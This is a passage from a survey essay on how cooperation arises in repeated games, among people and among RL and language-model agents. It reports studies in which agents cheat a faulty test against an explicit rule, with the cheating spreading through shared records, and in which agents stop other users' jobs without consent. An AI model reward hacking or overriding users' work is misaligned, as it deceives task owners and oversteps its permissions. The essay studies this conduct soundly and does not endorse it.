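This pattern fits a failure to act on foresight better than a general inability to learn games. It is less clear whether the lower-scoring players had forgotten the later loss or never worked it out.

Intelligence helped much less when the future mattered less. With the same payoffs and w = 0.5, cooperation was low in both groups, except in one higher-scoring session where it rose. Cooperation was still a possible equilibrium, but to make it worthwhile a player had to think the partner at least 38 per cent likely to cooperate, instead of 16 per cent. Higher scorers therefore did not cooperate unconditionally, and they often failed to reach an available cooperative outcome.

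How often people cooperated depended on their partners as well as their own scores. In further sessions, people of all scores played together. Cooperation in the lower-scoring sessions was about 14 per cent lower than in these mixed sessions, and each player earned about 3.5 points less a round. The higher-scoring sessions did not differ significantly from the mixed ones. Proto and colleagues suggest that the more intelligent players may have taught the others by responding consistently. Earnings in the mixed sessions tended to converge, so the higher scorers don't seem to have exploited anyone.

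These comparisons are much stronger evidence than a correlation between universities, because the experimenters decided who played with whom and kept the payoffs the same. But they could not assign intelligence, so some other trait that goes with high test scores may explain part of the difference. Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey lists intelligence among the traits with no robust effect, but it covered only an early version of this research.

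Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, found that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. More intelligent players trusted their partners less when those partners had lower scores. If a player's belief that the partner will cooperate falls below the level that cooperation requires, defecting becomes the sensible choice, and the partner never gets the chance to prove reliable.

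### Working memory

In *Working memory constrains human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1998), Manfred Milinski and Claus Wedekind interfered with players' memory. Some students played the repeated game without a break. After every move, others had to play a round of Memory, the card game in which players look for matching pairs.

When students played the prisoner's dilemma without interruptions, most used strategies resembling win-stay lose-shift, which depend on both players' last moves. The rest played more like Generous Tit for Tat, which depends only on the partner's last move. When students also played the card game Memory between rounds, more of them played like Generous Tit for Tat. Those who kept to the more demanding strategies earned more in the prisoner's dilemma but did worse at Memory, so the two tasks were competing for the same capacity.

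The experiment supports the models in one respect, since players with less memory to spare used simpler rules and could still reciprocate. It is weaker evidence about which strategies people normally use, because the later experiments in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey hardly ever found win-stay lose-shift itself, and related strategies are hard to distinguish in a short series of moves.

Even the free players remembered very little. The experiment reduced how much people could remember, whereas the simulations by Hilbe and colleagues added rounds of memory beyond the first. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would cooperate more if they could keep track of ten rounds instead of one.

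### Giving to those who gave

In *Cooperation through image scoring in humans* (2000), Wedekind and Milinski tested whether reputation promotes cooperation when nobody can return a favour. Students in a group took turns as donor and receiver. A donor could give up some money so that the receiver gained a larger amount, and the students knew they would never meet the same person with the roles reversed. Donors could see how often the receiver had given to others.

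Donors gave more often to receivers who had been generous. Image scoring and standing both predict this. Direct reciprocity can't explain it, and neither can a general wish to be kind, which would not distinguish between receivers. Refusing to help a known miser damages a donor's reputation under image scoring but not under standing.

Milinski and colleagues (2001) set up this case in *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity: image scoring or standing strategy?* One player in each group had secret instructions never to give. When people refused to give to this player, others tended to hold the refusal against them, as image scoring predicts. If people had used standing, the refusal would not have hurt their reputations.

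This is awkward for the theory, because image scoring breaks down in the models once players make mistakes. Milinski and colleagues suggested that people may not remember enough to use standing, because donors must also keep track of the people whom the receiver refused. The card-game experiment makes this plausible, but the result doesn't prove that people can't use standing. They may have ignored the excuse because it was hard to follow in a quick succession of anonymous players, and might readily accept it from a neighbour whose history they know well.

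### Gossip in place of observation

Outside the laboratory, people often hear how others behaved without seeing it themselves. Ralf Sommerfeld and colleagues (2007) studied this in *Gossip as an alternative for direct observation in games of indirect reciprocity*. Students played a giving game and wrote short comments on how other players had behaved. Later donors read these comments before deciding whether to give.

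Gossip was more positive about cooperative players than about uncooperative ones, and donors gave more after reading positive comments. A player's reputation could therefore influence people who had not seen the player's behavior, as in the models of gossip by Zhu and colleagues.

But gossip also swayed donors who could see the receiver's actual record, even when it only commented on facts they already had. In the models, a false report does harm because the listener has no better information. These donors had better information and were still influenced, so false reports could do damage even where the true record was public.

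### How far these results reach

None of the repeated-game experiments began with a population of defectors. Between 34 and 57 per cent of the New York students cooperated in the first round of their first game, depending on the combination of reward and w they faced. With a reward of 48 and w = 3/4, the share who cooperated was more than three times what was needed for cooperation to earn more than defection. The experiments are therefore good evidence about whether cooperation grows or collapses in a population that starts with both cooperators and defectors, but they provide almost no evidence about how the first reciprocators appear.

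Every student came to the experiments with years of practice at sharing, promising and gossiping, and knew what it meant to be called selfish. *Is intelligence at the root of cooperation?* (Collins, 2013) quotes the biologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who argue that much of what passes for individual human intelligence consists of tools learned from others. If they are right, a high test score in these experiments measures reasoning that builds on a large stock of shared norms. An agent that reasoned equally well without those norms might defect at the start and never discover the benefits of cooperation.

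The stakes were also small. A point in the New York experiment was worth 0.6 of a cent, so defecting against a cooperator in the game most favourable to cooperation gained about a cent. The students at Warwick earned about £20 on average. Larger sums might make people more careful or more tempted to defect.

The range of intelligence was also narrow, since even Warwick's lower-scoring group consisted largely of university students, who are on average more intelligent than the general population. A linear trend fitted to such a group is weak evidence about much less capable people and even weaker evidence about other kinds of agents. *Higher intelligence correlates with greater cooperation*, a forum post about Jones's study, raises the same objection and adds that other kinds of minds may not share human motives.

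Boyd and Richerson suspect that intelligence is more useful for defecting than for cooperating, because defection calls for trickery and deceit. The repeated games did not really test this idea, because players chose between two moves and then saw what their partner had done. A clever defector could not hide a defection, blame it on someone else or return under another name.

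## Experiments with AI agents that meet the same partner repeatedly

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different moves and comes to repeat those that earn more. Unlike students in laboratory experiments, the program starts without social norms, and nothing in the method itself favours kindness or revenge. Researchers can therefore use such programs to test whether self-interest and practice are enough to produce cooperation.

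### Learners that ignore each other's learning

Repeated meetings are usually not enough to make self-interested learners cooperate. Small neural networks that learn this way tend towards the strategy Always Defect. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) traces this result back to work by Sandholm and Crites in 1996. Cooperative equilibria exist in the repeated game, but *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) describes them as very hard for self-interested learners to reach.

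At the start of training, the two players choose more or less at random, so neither responds to the other and defecting scores higher. Both learn to defect before either has learned to retaliate, and from then on a player who cooperates scores 0 instead of 1. Axelrod's genetic algorithm recovered from a similar start because reciprocators in its population could meet each other, but a single pair of learners has no such population.

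*Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that programs with a memory of one round can learn to cooperate rather than defect by playing against themselves. The pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues studied used the same basic method and learned to charge high prices.

### Learners that anticipate each other's learning

Jakob Foerster and colleagues found a more reliable route to reciprocity in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). An ordinary learner adjusts its strategy θ₁ to raise its expected payoff V₁(θ₁, θ₂) and takes the partner's strategy θ₂ as given. Their learner, LOLA, raises

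V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

instead, where Δθ₂ is the change that the partner's next learning step will make. This change depends partly on θ₁, so LOLA favours behaviour that will teach the partner to cooperate. Two LOLA learners arrived at Tit for Tat, which, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), surprised the researchers.

LOLA needs a model of how its partner learns, and the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters in the network. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a second family of methods that avoid such a model. Agents using these methods instead observe over many learning steps how their own actions change the partner.

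In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) obtained cooperation without either technique. They trained neural networks that took in the whole history of a game. Each network played half its games against another learner and half against a random fixed strategy that responded only to the previous round. The researchers did not identify which kind of opponent the network faced. Networks trained this way learned to cooperate, but networks ended up defecting if they trained only against another learner or if the researchers identified the opponent at the start.

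The researchers trained further networks one step at a time to find out why. A network trained against varied opponents learned to work out its opponent's strategy during the game and adapt to it. This made it vulnerable to extortion, and a second network learned to push it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two networks that had learned extortion then trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Press and Dyson's fixed extortioners leave each other with 1 point a round, but these networks also adapt, so both become more cooperative.

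Every game lasted exactly 100 rounds. Weis and colleagues consider this long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end, but a more capable learner might learn which round is last and start defecting before it.

Piche and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning can override the human norms that language models absorb from their training text. They trained several open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, in three two-player games, with each player learning only from its own payoff. In all three games, average payoffs fell to the level of greedy play. The trained agents could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a 2025 OpenAI model that the researchers considered too cooperative when set to reason only briefly.

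Their remedy changes the training signal. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's usual result. Ordinary training strengthens an action in proportion to A₁, its advantage to the agent. Advantage Alignment, the method that Piche and colleagues adapted, uses

A₁ + β × A₂ × (sum of the agent's own earlier advantages),

where A₂ is the action's advantage to the partner, β sets the weight of the added term and recent rounds count most. After rounds that went well for the agent, training favours actions that help the partner, and after bad rounds it favours actions that hurt the partner. The trained models cooperated with each other and withstood an opponent that was learning to exploit them. Training requires the partner's payoffs, which competing companies may not want to share, though the finished agent can play without them.

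### Evolutionary tournaments with language models

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested models as their makers had released them. The starting population of 24 had two copies each of an OpenAI model, a Google Gemini model and ten conventional programs, such as Tit for Tat and grim trigger. Each agent played every other agent, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Strategies that scored well gained copies over five phases.

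The older models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the newer ones were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each prompt included the payoffs, the history of the match, the chance that the game would end after the current round, and an instruction to maximise the model's total score.

| Models | Chance of ending (w) | Gemini's cooperation | OpenAI model's cooperation | Final copies, Gemini and OpenAI |
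|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 10% (0.9) | 63% | 81% | 2 and 2 |
| Older | 25% (0.75) | 47% | 80% | 2 and 2 |
| Newer | 10% (0.9) | 85% | 88% | 2 and 3 |
| Newer | 25% (0.75) | 77% | 87% | 2 and 2 |
| Newer | 75% (0.25) | 2% | 96% | 16 and 0 |

With these payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if w is at least 1/2. Gemini 2.5 Flash was therefore right to defect when w was 0.25, and GPT-4o mini died out because it kept cooperating. Gemini and Suspicious Tit for Tat, which also defects first, were the only survivors. Gemini adapted best to the short horizon, but it also helped eliminate cooperation, and by the end every agent was defecting and earning about 1 point a round.

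Each model explained every move before making it. In a sample of these explanations, about 95 per cent of Gemini's and about 76 per cent of the OpenAI models' mentioned how long the game might last. When w was 0.25, Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned it in 146 of 148 sampled explanations and cooperated in only one of those 146 cases. GPT-4o mini mentioned it in three of ten explanations and cooperated every time. One of its explanations noted the 75 per cent chance of the game ending but gave building trust for later rounds as the reason to cooperate.

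Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the models' reasoning guided their moves. But a model's written reasons may not be the real causes of its behaviour, so Gemini's large change in behaviour is better evidence of foresight than its explanations are. The researchers also ran each tournament only once.

They describe a 25 per cent chance of ending as a point of balance because the newer models' tournament did not change at that setting. The copying rule may be a simpler explanation for the lack of change. It multiplies a strategy's number of copies by the square of the ratio of its score to the average, then rounds to a whole number, so a strategy with two copies still has two if it scores between 13 per cent below average and 11 per cent above.

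In a final tournament at w = 0.9, three language models played each other, a random player and a program that estimated which of four strategies its opponent was using. All three models cooperated in more than 90 per cent of their moves. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the estimating program each rose from four copies to six, Claude 3 Haiku rose from four to five, and GPT-4o mini fell from four to three. Claude 3 Haiku cooperated after 63 per cent of its opponents' betrayals and Gemini after 9 per cent, so models could succeed with very different degrees of forgiveness.

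### Newer models and the strategies they write

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tests GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash using a method that Willis and colleagues introduced in 2025. Each model writes 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in ordinary language, then turns them into code. The strategies play games of 1,000 rounds, and the three types compete in a population of 12 under the Moran process until one takes over.

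Zúñiga Bolívar tried three styles of prompt with each model, which gave 12 combinations. With equal starting numbers and no errors, the cooperative type won most often in ten combinations and the neutral type in the other two. When eight of the 12 players started out aggressive, the aggressive type won between 12 and 65 per cent of the time, depending on the combination, compared with the 67 per cent expected without selection. Reversing 10 per cent of moves raised the aggressive type's range to between 52 and 77 per cent.

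These results are better evidence of which strategies succeed than of what the models prefer, because the prompts asked for equal numbers of each type. Strategies that cooperate with each other have a large advantage in such long games. Under the standard prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies earned 3 points a round from each other, while its aggressive ones earned about 1 from everybody. Even the mostly aggressive populations were one-third cooperative or neutral, far more than reciprocators need to spread in games of this length.

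When the models criticised and rewrote their strategies, the aggressive strategies closed some of the gap in payoffs. Zúñiga Bolívar warns that refining strategies may make aggression more viable. But with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference in cooperation rates between the two types also shrank, from 56 to 16 percentage points, and the rewritten aggressive strategies earned 2.4 points a round from each other, up from 1. Much of their improvement seems to have come from being less aggressive.

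Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Not a Monolith*, repeated the test with four models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. This time GPT-5.4 Mini turned all the strategies into code, so differences in the models' programming ability could not affect the comparison. With equal starting numbers and the standard prompt, the aggressive type won 1 per cent of the time with Qwen3-Max's strategies and 9 per cent with DeepSeek's. The average across the four companies was 5 per cent, the same as for the Western models.

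The cooperative type won most often in only six of the 12 combinations, and the neutral type in the other six. This is weak evidence of a difference from Western models, because the neutral and cooperative strategies always cooperated with each other under the standard prompt, so chance largely determined which of the two took over. When DeepSeek V4 wrote the code instead, the cooperative type won most often in nine combinations.

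Zúñiga Bolívar reports that Willis and colleagues later got contrary results in a larger simulation. They tested hundreds of agents that copied successful strategies and found that newer models produced worse outcomes for the group. Nobody has yet established whether the difference comes from the size of the population or the way strategies spread.

### Whether better reasoning reduces cooperation

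Proto and colleagues found that people with higher scores on a reasoning test cooperated more in repeated games. Language models that reason at length before answering seem to do the opposite, at least in single-round games. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had models play a single-round prisoner's dilemma 100 separate times. GPT-4o cooperated 95 times and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 only 16 times. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 96 times and its reasoning version three times. DeepSeek's V3 cooperated only three times, and its reasoning model R1 never did.

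A selfish player should defect in a single game, so these trials show that the reasoning models were less generous or understood the payoffs better, not that they were worse at sustaining a relationship.

Li and Shirado also had groups of four play a public goods game for ten rounds. Players chose whether to contribute to a fund, which was doubled and divided equally, so a contributor got back half of its own contribution. Players averaged 3,932 points in groups of four GPT-4o players and 740 in groups of four o1 players. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall. The researchers told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, not that the game would repeat, so a player with foresight had little basis for estimating what cooperation might earn later.

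In another experiment, GPT-4o had to reason in steps before playing a single public goods game. Its cooperation fell from 96 per cent to 33 per cent with 15 steps. This comparison is cleaner than one between two different models, but GPT-4o chose the steps, and in one example the last step was to ensure its own self-interest.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests repetition better. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds and could see what had happened in the last five. Each round, they could choose to join a group that allowed rewards and punishments. Everyone had 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a fund, which multiplied contributions by 1.6. Members of the group that allowed rewards and punishments had another 20 tokens to spend on them. Each token could add 1 to another player's payoff or take away 3.

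If all seven join this group, a player who keeps its 20 tokens gains about 15, because contributing them would have returned only 4.6. The other six can punish this free-rider by spending only one token each, which takes away 18 tokens, more than the player gained. Each player earns 52 tokens a round if everyone contributes fully and 40 if no one contributes.

| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Average payoff per round |
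|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 |

The bottom five are all reasoning models, and each contributed less than any of the other four. But o3-mini contributed more and earned less when it reasoned more, and at high effort it earned less than it would have if everyone had free-ridden. It also used more punishment relative to rewards at higher effort, which may explain part of the loss. High-effort o3-mini and o1-preview each ran only once, so their figures are uncertain.

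People in the original version of this experiment punished more than they rewarded, while every language model did the reverse. The players' labels also changed every round, so a model could punish a low contributor immediately but could not identify that player later and treat it differently. The results therefore concern group norms more than direct reciprocity.

A more capable model may cooperate more when it knows that it will probably meet the same partner again. In the tournaments by Payne and Alloui-Cros, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated more than its predecessor when the chance of another round, w, was 0.9, and it stopped cooperating only when w was so low that future rounds hardly mattered. The higher-scoring people in Proto and colleagues' experiments likewise cooperated much less at a lower w. More capable agents may respond more to incentives, which lowers cooperation in single games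 and can raise it in long ones.

Not all newer models respond this way. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Six players with 40 units each had ten rounds to contribute a total of 120. If they fell short, they would lose everything they had kept with probability p. Reaching the target is best for the group only when p is above 1/2, yet four of the five models contributed about an equal share of the target at every level of risk above zero. Four also contributed when there was no risk, although giving could only lower their payoff. When asked separately, several models correctly identified the better choice at different risks, but they still contributed about the same amount at each risk in the game.

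Cooperation of this kind resembles a fixed habit and would be easy to exploit. Whether it would survive selection depended on the population. Within one group, whoever contributes less earns more, so selection in a population of six favoured the model that gave least. When the risk was moderate or high, selection in a population of 30 that formed groups at random favoured a model that gave exactly its fair share, because groups that reached the target kept their savings.

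### Teams that share resources and examples

Agents that work for different people often have to share something. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared teams of agents, one per user, with a single coordinating agent that served everyone. They used Qwen3.8-max, Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 sol and GPT-5.6 terra, though not every model in every test.

In one setting, agents ran jobs for 4 to 16 researchers on a shared computing budget that was too small for all of them. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30 per cent of the best possible value, compared with 64 per cent for a coordinator and 7 per cent for teams that couldn't communicate. In a clinic with a full calendar, where facts about urgent patients arrived over several calls, GPT-5.6-sol teams succeeded with 57 per cent of patients and the coordinator with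 93 per cent.

GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Claude Opus 5 agents never did. But runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Inaction seems to have been a larger problem. As teams grew from four to 16 agents, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that did anything fell from 82 to 25 per cent.

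The remedies also suggest that selfishness was not the main cause. In the clinic, stricter instructions about booking urgent patients and acting on information from other callers raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from about 70 to 95 per cent, which was better than the coordinator achieved. A lead agent that ranked the jobs by value helped the teams with the computing budget. Agents that are willing to cooperate can therefore fail if nobody decides whose request comes first, a difficulty that the two-player prisoner's dilemma leaves out.

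Agents can also learn bad behaviour from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking an explicit rule. GPT-5.6 Luna agents working alone cheated this way 7 per cent of the time. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those that had seen only honest work. One accepted cheat in the record raised the rate from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

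Vaid then placed one permanent cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Over three rounds, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the other agents. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share of agents cheating reached only 12 per cent.

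In the models of selection, imitation helps cooperation when cooperators visibly earn more. Here the record marked cheating as successful, so imitation spread cheating instead. Success was not the only influence, since 34 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected. The example also showed agents how to pass a test that every honest solution failed.

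The cheating wronged whoever had set the task but did not harm the other agents, so this was not a prisoner's dilemma between them, and a reciprocator would have had no reason to retaliate. The habit was also limited in the networks, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem.

### How the wording affects the result

Language models are trained on a lot of writing about the prisoner's dilemma, so a model that plays Tit for Tat may be repeating advice from its training data. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that an uncertain ending and unfamiliar opponents make memorised answers less useful. But the same literature recommends defecting when the game is likely to end, which is what Gemini did. This shows that Gemini can apply the right rule to a stated probability, but not whether it could work out the rule in a situation its training data didn't cover.

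To disguise the game, Piche and colleagues removed its name and called the moves A and B. In Zúñiga Bolívar's first study, one style of prompt presented the game as a real situation, such as a trade negotiation. With equal starting numbers, this raised the aggressive type's success from 2 to 24 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 2 to 12 per cent for GPT-5.4 Mini. Some of the cooperation under the standard prompt may therefore depend on recognising the game.

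Huynh and colleagues found that neutral wording changed little, but telling the models that only their own final cash payoff mattered reduced most of their contributions at zero risk. Given that goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna gave little at low risk and its fair share at high risk. A single sentence also mattered in Vaid's experiments, where 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated before seeing any example when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Four of 68 team agents cheated without that sentence and with an equally empty record.

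Changing an agent's goal can remove the dilemma. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) tested Qwen3 14b, Phi4 reasoning and Cogito 14b in two teams of three. Qwen3 and Phi4 cooperated most when they played repeated games with both teammates and rivals, which the researchers attribute to combining repeated play with competition between teams. But the prompt in that condition also included an instruction to seek the highest team score. Under the payoffs in the prompt, two teammates earn 6 points together if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both do. Cooperating with a teammate therefore always raises the team's score, so an agent following the instruction could cooperate with teammates without any interest in reciprocity.

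Results from one model may not apply to another, even with identical prompts. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) had nine open-weight models repeat an earlier experiment in which people played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a network. Cooperation varied sharply between models. On a grid of 625 players, a version of Llama 4 came closest to the human average, with 29 per cent cooperation against 37 per cent for people. But its players differed much less from one another than people did, and they responded differently to their neighbours' previous moves.

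## Experiments with AI agents that can see reputations, hear gossip or sign contracts

An agent that meets a new partner every round has no memory of that partner, so to cooperate safely it needs something else, such as a record of how the partner treated others, a report from someone who has met it, or an agreement that a third party enforces. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these arrangements with ordinary repeated play, using the same language models and games for each.

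### Six models and four games

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasoned before answering and one that didn't. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points and gave the moves neutral labels. There were four games:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation paid 2 points and mutual defection 1. A player who defected on a cooperator earned 3 and left the cooperator with nothing.
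- In the public goods game, three players each kept a point or contributed it to a fund, which grew by half and paid out equally to everyone.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each chose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices matched, each seller earned that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earned the lower price plus 2, and the other earned the lower price minus 2.
- In the trust game, an investor could entrust money to a partner, who could share the proceeds or keep them. If both cooperated, each earned 10. A partner who kept the proceeds earned 20 and the investor nothing. If the investor held back and the partner wouldn't have shared, each earned 4.

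Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the payoffs so that 0 was the payoff when everyone defected and 1 was the payoff when everyone cooperated. When the models played each game once with no further arrangement, they averaged 0.07. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in three of the games, and the other five almost always defected. These five included Qwen3-30B, which is not a reasoning model, and Gemini with its reasoning switched off, although earlier experiments had found that reasoning models cooperated less than others in games played once.

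### Five arrangements

With repetition, the same players had a 0.8 probability of meeting again after each round and could see their last three rounds. By the grim trigger formula, cooperation can be an equilibrium if this probability is at least 0.25 in the traveller's dilemma, 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma and public goods game, and 0.625 in the trust game.

Each round, players met a random partner and saw what had happened in that partner's last three rounds. The chance of another round was the same.

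With longer records, players also saw what their partners' past partners had done in earlier rounds, and so on further back. A rule like simple standing needs this information because under it an agent can refuse to help a known defector without losing its good reputation.

**Mediators.** Players could let a mediator choose their move, knowing in advance what it would do. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player whose partner delegates earns 2 by delegating too and 1 by defecting. If the partner acts independently, delegating earns the same as defecting, so a selfish player never loses by delegating.

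Players could sign contracts that set payments based on their moves, and a contract took effect only if everyone signed. For example, a contract in the prisoner's dilemma might let anyone who cooperates collect 2 points from the other player. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each keeps the 2 points earned in the game. If only one cooperates, the defector earns 3 points but pays 2, while the cooperator earns nothing from the game but collects 2. Cooperating therefore earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does.

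The models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each model proposed one, all the players voted for the proposals they approved of, and the one with the most votes took effect.

Tewolde and colleagues proved that each arrangement except the simpler records can support full cooperation in a subgame perfect equilibrium. This is a set of strategies that no player would want to abandon after any history of play, even one the equilibrium would never produce, so it rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out. The proofs use strategies similar to grim trigger or, for the longer records, a standing rule. For repetition and longer records, the result also requires a high enough chance of another round.

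With the simpler records, the proof gives only a Nash equilibrium, which may rest on empty threats. The same is true for repetition and longer records when players see only a few rounds, as in the experiments. Everyone defecting also remains an equilibrium under every arrangement, so the theorem shows that cooperation is possible but doesn't show that agents will reach it.

### What the models did

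The last column gives the average after a simulation of selection among the six models.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Partners' records | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | Not tested |
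| Longer records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Mediators | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models, game and arrangement only three times, so they draw their conclusions from totals across more than 50,000 decisions. The gap between repetition and reputation is large in every game.

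Contracts and mediators did well partly because a group needs only one good proposal. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts would have made contributing at least as good as keeping the point, whatever the others did. Mediators scored lower than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when a good mediator was available. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was the best move but then picked a move at random to stay unpredictable. Unlike repetition, both arrangements also need someone reliable to carry out the mediator's promises or collect the payments.

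### Why records helped so little

The average score in the trust game makes reputation look more effective than it was. The two players earn 20 points between them if the investor entrusts the money, whether or not the partner shares it, and 8 if the investor holds back. The average score therefore depends only on how often investors entrusted the money, which was about two-thirds of the time when they could see their partners' records. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, the score measures how often players cooperated, and it was much lower. In the traveller's dilemma, the average payoff equals the lower of the two prices, which was 2.12 when players could see their partners' records, barely above the minimum.

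In the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, every model except the two versions of Gemini free-rode or undercut its partner at least half the time. Many agents therefore had a defection on their record before anyone could reward good behaviour. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that when partners change, a few defectors can spoil cooperation for everyone.

The models also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, contrary to the image-scoring strategy. Timing may explain this, because partners lacked a record only in the first round. If cooperation fell over time for any reason, agents would appear to treat cooperators worse than strangers. The records did have some effect, since agents defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners who had just defected.

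The models' written reasoning suggests the same weakness. Another language model classified the explanations and sometimes found reciprocity among the reasons given in repeated games, but not in games with records, where 58 per cent of explanations mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions.

Agents scored lower with longer records than with simple ones in all four games, though the difference was small outside the trust game. When Tewolde and colleagues varied the length of the records and the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma, agents did worse with longer records in three of the five settings and better in two. So it is safer to conclude that the extra information didn't help than that it did harm. The models may have had trouble using long, nested histories.

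With simple records, average payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 1.54 to 1.32 points as the chance of another round rose from 0.7 to 0.9. If the agents had weighed the later effects of a bad record, payoffs should have risen, because a good record should be more valuable when another round is more likely.

### Selection among the models

To simulate selection, the researchers gave each model an equal share of a population and applied replicator dynamics for 1,000 steps. Without any arrangement, selection removed the more cooperative models and the average fell from 0.07 to 0.02. The average rose from 0.59 to 0.99 with repetition, because models that failed to establish cooperation earned less and lost their shares until the remaining models cooperated with each other almost all the time. Repetition then did nearly as well as mediators and contracts, even though nobody enforced cooperation.

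Exploiting others brought only temporary success, as it had for Harrington in Axelrod's ecological run. In one simulation of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B began with the second-highest payoff and ended with the second-lowest.

Like Axelrod's, this simulation also changed the shares of existing models without creating new ones. All six had learned from human writing, and several could already reciprocate, so the result is weak evidence about a population that starts with only defectors. The result also relies on the payoffs from a small number of matches.

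The same simulation was not possible for reputation because it needs a payoff for each combination of models, and in a game with records an agent's payoff depends on everyone its partners have met. Selection might have removed the models that defected in the first round, improving the others' records, or it might have favoured the models that exploited trusting partners.

### Gossip among self-interested agents

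Zhu and colleagues proved that gossip can support cooperation between agents that never meet twice, and also tested this with eight language models. Nine agents running the same model played a donation game in which a donor could give up 1 point to give the recipient 5. The recipient then published a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Donors could read every earlier message. Each agent had four turns as a donor, and the researchers ran each condition five times.

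In most conditions the prompts described a game that would never end and set γ, the weight on future payoffs. Cooperation can be an equilibrium only with gossip, no known last round, and a γ of at least c/b, which is 0.2 here. The table gives the percentage of turns in which donors gave. Only the second column of results meets all three requirements.

| Model | No gossip, γ = 0.99 | Gossip, γ = 0.99 | Gossip, γ = 0.1 | Gossip, known last round |
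|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 1 | 2 |
| Kimi K2 | 0 | 73 | 52 | 0 |
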